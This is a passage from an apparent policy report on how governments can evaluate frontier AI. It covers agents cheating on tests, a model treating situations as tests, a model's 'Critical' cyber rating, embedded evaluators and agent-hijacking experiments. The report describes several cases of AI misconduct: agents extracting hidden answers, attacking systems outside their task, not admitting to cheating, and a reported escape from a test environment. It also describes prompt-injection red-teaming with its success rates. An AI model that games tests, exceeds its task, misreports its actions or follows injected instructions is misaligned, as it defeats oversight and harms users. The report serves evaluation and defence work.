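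But a shortcut may reveal a skill that the test was not built to measure. The CVE-Bench cases reveal little such skill, because overloading a server takes little expertise. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes a more worrying case. AISI had accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The score alone would have recorded only that the agent failed the test, but the transcript showed that it would attack a system outside its task, which is evidence about its propensities as well as its abilities.

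In June 2026, cheating left METR without a usable estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The time horizon here is the length of software task the model could complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
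|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every shortcut as a failure can understate an agent's ability, because the agent might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

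METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is a serious loss for a government, because an outside test is supposed to provide evidence that does not depend on the developer. Evaluators can at least preserve what they learned by reporting honest successes and shortcuts separately and describing what each shortcut required.

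### Cheating by newer models

AISI used an AI monitor to look for attempted cheating in its cyber tests, and found it in every model it checked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases. CAISI's table counts only successful cheating, so comparing the two does not show that cheating has increased.

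The agents searched for solutions online, attacked machines that were not part of the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks that training methods, including those meant to improve a model's behaviour, strongly affect how often it cheats. But five models are too few to rule out a link with capability, and the researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more.

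AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not much more useful, since it often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

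To the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any of its published results, because staff review the transcripts by hand. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise a shortcut. METR warns that if a future model shows much less bad behaviour, evaluators may not be able to tell whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection.

### What the remedies cost

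CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends several changes and acknowledges that none suits every test. The most direct is to repair the tasks. Evaluators can delete files that give away the answer, stop agents from editing anything used in scoring, and add hidden checks. Specialists must first spend time finding each loophole, and new models may find others. Repairs also make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

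Cutting off the internet prevents agents from looking up answers, but makes the test less realistic. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read technical documentation, as a human expert would. It now runs coding tests fully offline, but in cyber tests it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites. Before it tightened its controls, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. An offline test may therefore understate what an attacker's agent could do, and an official reading the score needs to know how much internet access the agent had.

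Writing clear rules takes less effort, but evaluators can easily get them wrong. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers. Its CVE-Bench instructions, however, were too strict. They prohibited looking up any additional information about a flaw, even though human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new instructions allow this but prohibit looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. CAISI also now warns agents that they will fail if they cause the required effect without using the intended flaw.

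Evaluators need to enforce a test's rules, or models that break them gain an advantage over models that comply. When violations are rare, evaluators can find and discard the affected runs. When they are common, CAISI suggests using a model judge to mark them as failures automatically, although such judges also make errors. Strict rules can make a test measure one skill more accurately, but real attackers don't follow them, so the test may give officials less information about the full range of what an agent might try.

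Transcript review preserves realism because it doesn't change the test, but it takes the most labour. AISI analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent tests, each dozens of pages long.

AI reviewers reduce this work but don't eliminate it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 10,000 runs succeeded through cheating, and a tool caught all 30 but also wrongly flagged 2% of the honest runs. People would have to read about 230 transcripts instead of 10,000. Only 13% of the flagged runs would involve successful cheating, so a government that relied on the tool's unchecked flags would greatly overstate the problem.

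Evaluators have begun to share the work of building these tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and others that covers each step of the analysis, from preparing the transcripts to checking the reviewer's accuracy. AISI also helped build Inspect Scout, a free program for analyzing transcripts.

CAISI recommends sharing transcripts as well. SWE-bench's documentation did not specify whether agents should have internet access, and CAISI had to read transcripts posted by other evaluators to learn that they ran the benchmark without it. But publishing transcripts can expose commercial secrets or the answers to a private test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by releasing only a representative sample.

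### Tests on unreleased data

A model's training data may also have included the test answers, and blocking internet access doesn't fix this. Evaluators can use new questions, as in the rebuilt version of ExploitBench. They can also keep the questions or answers private, which NAAIMES recommends to reduce the risk.

In July 2026 NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on private data. According to NIST (2026), outside organisations submit original datasets that nobody else can access, together with a task to perform on them. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data and scores them in the same way. The organisations learn how leading models perform on their kind of work, and the developers learn how their models compare with competitors'.

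The programme is still small. A NIST road map (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model. These first tests concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually aims to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, and it plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its score.

Keeping test data private makes it much harder for a model to memorise the answers or find them online, but it does not fix faulty scoring. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks and still had the highest rate of successful cheating in the study. Privacy can also make faults harder to find, because outside researchers cannot inspect the questions. The data may also become less useful over time, since developers who submit many versions of a model can use the scores to tune it to the test without seeing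 the questions.

Even a score achieved without cheating may not predict performance on other tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting results on its few datasets to carry over to new data and tasks. None of its first three tests involves an agent working on a long task, so a government cannot yet learn much from AITE about cyberattacks.

NIST also published broader guidance in 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft in January that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for AI agents as well as language models. A NIST report in February applied statistical models to the scores of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, and found that these often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better statistics help with chance variation but don't correct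 scores inflated by cheating. In August, NIST released a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests".

A model may still suspect that it is being tested when evaluators use private data and better scoring. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so the results of even a careful evaluation may not hold after release. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any suspicion a model expresses,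 but adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Closer monitoring may not make up for this, because several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

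## How OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was judged to have critical hacking ability

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. OpenAI published its threshold, many of its test results and a dated series of announcements, so outsiders can follow much of how the scores led to the decision.

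### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has "High" cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with sensible protections) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

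A model reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches "Critical" if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a model rated High is released. If a model is rated Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, partly because the model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

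The definition of Critical gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warns that AI could massively help human attackers before it automates their work. The 2025 espionage campaign came close to this, since its operators made the main decisions themselves.

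Other developers set different thresholds, as the comparison in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows. Microsoft also has a "Critical" level, but a model can reach it by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. One of Meta's thresholds concerns whether a model can find flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and do so for well below the black-market price. A government therefore can't assume that two companies mean the same thing by a critical model.

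### From suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Acting on suspicion makes sense for a rule meant to protect the development process, because proof might arrive only after the damage is done.

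OpenAI was already dealing with a related incident in which other OpenAI models, during internal cyber tests, had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but both events led OpenAI to tighten its controls. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

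OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. It now required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

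It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and some Astra work continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI hasn't announced when it specified safeguards that met the Critical standard, so outsiders can't tell whether all development should have been halted until then.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it assessed Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in September matches the 2025 text almost word for word.

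OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra had met the threshold for critical hacking ability and that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Vetted defenders would later get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The Critical rating describes the underlying model, but these restrictions leave most customers with only part of its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, gives results for requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is usable. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

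### What each test contributed

OpenAI and Irregular used several kinds of test. The table gives the main ones for which they published figures or a clear outcome.

| Test | Task | Astra's result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 100% | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
| OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench | Exploit 20 more recent V8 flaws | Far more successes than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two new zero-days | Covers one browser component |
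| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 99.2% within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Analysing a program is only part of an attack |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 targets, against one | Real systems have further layers of protection |
| Expert-supervised trials | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Success on both | Says little about other kinds of system |
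| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 | Few challenges at the top level |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 59% average success, against 27% | Only ten scenarios |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered, from 2024. An attacker could benefit from such a memory, but the score was supposed to measure how well Astra could exploit the flaw it was given. OpenAI built the newer set because of this concern.

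The expert-supervised trials match the threshold's wording most closely. Staff gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised only for safety and to check the results, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. An automatic grader might have accepted it, but the experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

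In the operating system trial, Astra succeeded within 12 hours. The attack gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, so it did not show that Astra could get in from outside.

OpenAI describes "several" such trials but gives detailed results for only these two targets, so readers can't tell whether Astra failed on others. V8 also appears in four of OpenAI's benchmarks, including two that the table leaves out. These benchmarks and the browser trial provide strong evidence about browsers, but much less about the industrial and financial systems in OpenAI's own disaster scenarios. The judgment that Astra can break "many" critical systems is therefore partly an extrapolation.

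No published formula connects these results to the rating. For its biology tests, OpenAI gives indicative pass marks and explains where they came from, such as the scores of human experts, but its account of the cyber tests includes no pass marks. The company weighed the results as a whole and judged that Astra met the definition. That is reasonable when the definition is so broad, but another group could look at the same scores and disagree.

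### Irregular's mixed verdict

Irregular found that the success rate on FrontierCyber rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the top level, Elite. Astra's attacks worked against real products, including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile phone.

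The difficulty labels are the designers' predictions, and they did not match how hard the challenges were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The lack of any successes in the seven Elite challenges also offers limited reassurance, because the 95% interval for the true success rate on challenges of that kind extends to about 41%.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, which requires success against hardened targets, but the tests were set up differently. Irregular's browser challenge ran without the sandbox, a major protection, while Astra got through the sandbox in OpenAI's trial. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, and Irregular did not publish its time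 or token limits.

Irregular's results support the claim that Astra was a large advance on its predecessor. They neither confirm nor refute the Critical rating, because Irregular and OpenAI did not publish a common standard for what counts as a hardened system.

### Whether capability scores measure risk

Even with a correct rating, a government would not know how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new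 kinds of attack possible.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information. Language models write such messages well, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The difficulty of writing these messages may never have held criminals back.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also gave three models 100 realistic requests for help with hacking tasks. The models complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help saved attackers little effort and was useful mainly to people who already had technical skills.

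They consider the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test broadly to get early warning. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities.

Astra's test results partly address the objection. Finding zero-days takes scarce, expensive labor, so automating it is more likely to remove a bottleneck than automating emails. Each success in Irregular's tests also cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. However, Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection. OpenAI also did not publish how long skilled people with conventional tools would have taken to break the same browser, so the gain for a well-funded attacker is unknown.

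OpenAI considered three scenarios of real-world disaster: a self-spreading exploit, disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that each attack requires, but the system card does not include the resulting estimates.

The 2025 paper's evidence about adoption is out of date, because attackers have since used AI agents in the cases described earlier. But its reasoning still applies, and it implies that a "Critical" rating gives officials a poor basis for forecasting how many attacks will happen. The rating is still a good reason to demand stronger safeguards, because waiting for evidence of harm would defeat their purpose.

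### Combining the evidence in a probabilistic model

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also think that many thresholds rely too heavily on capability tests. They propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain factors influence which others. Each factor has a probability that depends on the factors pointing to it, and new evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the others. They illustrate the method with phishing.

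A very simple version for Astra, with invented numbers, might begin with evaluators giving a 50% probability that the model meets the Critical definition. They think a model that meets it would pass the browser trial 90% of the time, and a weaker one 20% of the time. When Astra passes, the probability rises to 82% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10)). Then they learn that Astra solved no Elite challenges, a result they would expect from half of Critical models and 95% of weaker ones, so the probability falls to 70%.

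Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards within a year, and defenders have a 30% chance of failing to stop the resulting attack. If severe harm requires all three conditions, its probability is about 2% (0.70 × 0.10 × 0.30). Halving the attackers' chance of getting past the safeguards would halve that figure, so officials could compare the benefits of better safeguards and better defences.

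The method also shows exactly where people disagree. Someone who thinks a weaker model would pass the browser trial 60% of the time would put the probability that Astra is Critical at 44% instead of 70%.

Many of the numbers needed to apply this method to the real Astra decision are missing. OpenAI has not published how many expert trials failed or how often users get past the safeguards. The V8 tests also overlap, so evaluators who counted each as independent evidence would become too confident. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative while allowing for uncertainty, but a figure of 2% based on guesses could mislead a minister more than the word "Critical" does. For now, a government would get more from the method by using it to identify the most important missing number and then asking the developer for it.

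### Who checked the decision

OpenAI's leadership made the final judgement about the company's own model, after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The group also had a confidential report on the safeguards, but only a summary is public. A committee of the board oversees such decisions.

Outside checks before release were limited. The system card's assessment of cyber capability includes results from only one outside tester, Irregular. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks, which the company then addressed.

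AISI's part of the system card covered Astra's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it. In one simulation, the agent attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI had limited time and could not finish all its planned work on monitoring. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had three days. AISI's Zero Energy result, which supported the Critical rating, came two months after the release.

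Later in September, the heads of leading AI companies promised closer scrutiny by embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

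Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), these organizations publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

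In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. That right is valuable because readers of a redacted report can at least learn what the assessors could not examine.

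These arrangements might not catch a mistaken cyber rating. Apollo's team will study whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, but its three minimum topics are monitoring of agents inside the company, security controls on them and the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). A government that wants outsiders to check hacking ability would have to ask for that specifically.

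### What a government would need for its own verdict

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out pre-deployment evaluations and support independent assessments.

A government would first need its own definition of unacceptable hacking ability, with examples of systems that count as hardened and some idea of how many the model must defeat. The US government has such a threshold, but it is classified. Officials would also have to decide whether crossing the threshold should trigger more testing, restrictions on access or a delay.

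Government evaluators would need access to the model with and without its safeguards, records of every expert trial (including the failures), and the confidential safeguards report. With enough specialists, they could run similar trials on isolated copies of a country's most important systems, such as those that control its electricity supply, and time skilled people on the same tasks for comparison. They would have to report any zero-days they found to the software's makers without leaking them.

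All this requires preparation. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it had already spent months building the range it used. OpenAI first announced its suspicion about GPT-6 Astra 27 days before releasing the model. A government that waited for the company's firm conclusion would have had two days before the release.

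## Testing agents that governments will use themselves

Governments also want AI agents to help their own staff sort email, search files and draft plans. Before buying one, a department needs to know whether an outsider can redirect it, because an agent that reads a civil servant's email will read messages from strangers, some of whom may be hostile.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent carries them out. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, attributes the weakness to the model receiving its trusted instructions and the untrusted material as a single input, with no clear separation between them. An attacker may therefore be able to hijack a government's agent by sending an email, without breaking into the government's network.

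### CAISI's hijacking experiments

CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging system and a bank. In each test, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across material that directs it to do something malicious. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

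Staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding malicious tasks with more serious consequences. These included running a program from an untrusted source, sending a user's files to a stranger and emailing deceptive links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out each of these three tasks.

CAISI and AISI then formed a red team, a group that acts as the attacker, to develop attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the office that uses the agent.

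A department that relied on the 11% figure would have underestimated the danger more than sevenfold. A new model may resist the attacks in an old test and still have weaknesses nobody has looked for, so CAISI concluded that evaluators need to adapt their attacks to each model.

Most tests try each attack once, but an attacker can easily send the same email many times. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success, each would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts, so the 80% average means that some attacks failed nearly every time.

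CAISI recommends reporting the results for each malicious task separately, partly because the consequences differ so much. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which had a high success rate, was to run a malicious program that could give the attacker a way into other systems. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but a department handling medical or tax records might still consider it the most important result.

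### A public competition to hijack agents

A small red team can miss attacks that a larger group would find. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

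That result alone is weak evidence about the models' security, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. A model that failed an average of once in every 10,000 attempts would have had about an 85% chance of failing at least once. The large differences between models are more useful to a buyer. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a department can't substitute general test scores for a hijacking test.

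Attacks that worked on more secure models often worked on less secure ones too, but the reverse was much less common. Evaluators can therefore save effort by developing attacks against a secure model and reusing them on others. Attacks developed only against less secure models could make a more secure one look safer than it is.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that covered 37 kinds of malicious behaviour in its main rounds. Participants could see how the agent responded and refine an attack before submitting it, which many real attackers could not do. The organisers turned off extended reasoning in most of the models to be fair to those without it, so a department that uses a model with reasoning switched on could face a different level of risk.

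Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New rounds give evaluators fresh attacks, which they need because developers can use the old ones to improve their models.

### The DeepSeek comparison

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

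NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could be 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, and which it was would matter to a department choosing an agent. The ratio also doesn't show whether the American models were safe enough to use. CAISI's red team had earlier hijacked one of the better American models in most of its attempts.

CAISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini achieved similar results to the best DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

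Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. He is right that an agent can be easy to hijack without its maker sabotaging it, but a department can reject an agent for giving login details to strangers even if there is no evidence of sabotage.

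TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service. This is another problem with the comparison, because a developer can add filters to its service that the downloaded version lacks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later Chinese model, explains this choice in more detail. For its security tests, CAISI left the American companies' safeguards on, as they are for the public. It ran the Chinese models without additional safeguards, as an organisation would get them by downloading and hosting them itself. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese companies' services might give different results. The comparison is useful to a department choosing between these two options, but it can't show how much of the difference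 comes from the models rather than the safeguards. A department that plans to add its own filters should repeat the test with them in place.

Before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI checked for errors in its own hosting by reproducing the developer's published score on a science quiz, as NIST reports. The check was sensible, but it could not show that the model would resist hijacking equally well on another host.

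The GLM-5.2 assessment also used a newer private test, HijackEval, which places the agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so CAISI said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more secure than other open-weight models. The result is still a good reason not to treat DeepSeek's weakness as typical of all Chinese models.

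### What the Kimi K3 assessment left out

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks. It included no hijacking results, so a department considering Kimi K3 for its staff would learn little about whether outsiders could redirect the model.

The published comparison also has weaknesses as a measure of cyber ability. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench's 41 browser tasks alone, but used more tests for the other models. They said Kimi K3's hosting had limited which tests they could run, and they gave its overall score a wider margin of error.

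Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. With no successes in 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on tasks of this kind could still be up to about 9%.

Small differences on this benchmark should be treated with caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment earlier in July, almost three points lower than in the joint assessment. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, the other Chinese model, is more convincing. Kimi K3 also did better on the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 of the 32 steps.

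The token limit may also have held Kimi K3 back on the network if the model needs more text than others to reach the same point. Evaluators could check this by extending the runs.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain the gap. The benchmark scores can't settle this because they don't show how a model was trained.

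The institutes called their assessment preliminary. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as other open-weight models once its weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

By then the comparison was becoming outdated. On 17 September, less than two months after the joint assessment, CAISI rated the newer GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which sells Claude, published this work, so a government would want to repeat this comparison itself.

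In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna criticised CAISI for another omission. He said it had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked about reports that it had been blocked from publishing assessments. The DeepSeek evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on propaganda or censorship. A department that wants an agent to summarise foreign news or draft briefings would need to test for both, because a slanted summary can mislead officials even if nobody has hijacked the agent.

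Khanna also cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from another organisation's test environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment measured capability, not propensity, so it gave little indication of whether the model would escape in this way.

### CAISI's request for information on agent security

In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure AI agents. MeriTalk reported that CAISI wanted to know which risks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how to test, monitor and restrict agents in use. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems. It excluded chatbots and the use of agents for cyberattacks, but included models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong goals without an attacker being involved.

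*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the American think tank the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, concentrates on standards and procurement. Its central argument is that most failures happen because an agent had permissions it should never have been given. If a department prevents an agent from emailing anyone outside the organisation, for example, an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot make it email files to an outside address. Evaluators should therefore test the agent with the permissions it will have at work.

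The foundation wants agencies to test agents before first use and again after significant updates or changes in configuration. It proposes that CAISI build a national testing service, with help from the Department of Energy's laboratories, for agencies without their own specialists. The submission also cites a security company that found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among about 10,700 (almost 8%) in one marketplace for agents. A test of the agent as delivered would miss any that staff installed later.

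The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses more on what happens after an agent starts work. Even an agent with valid credentials and suitable permissions can depart from its assigned purpose. The foundation proposes a separate layer of oversight that can detect this and intervene, and a standard way to report near misses, such as blocked hijacking attempts. It also wants CAISI to explore limits on the total risk an agent can take during a long job. It recommends a common system of credentials for access to the most powerful cyber abilities, in place of each company's own rules.

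The two approaches are compatible, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies also supports monitoring and human oversight. Near-miss reports would be particularly useful to evaluators because they would show which attacks agents face in practice. Retesting after each update is easier to write into a contract, but it depends on someone knowing the agent has changed.

### Why a military acceptance test can expire

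An agent with a memory can change without a software update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in systems that help commanders direct their forces. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched a project of this kind, Agent Network, whose agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised to test the agents rigorously throughout their development and use.

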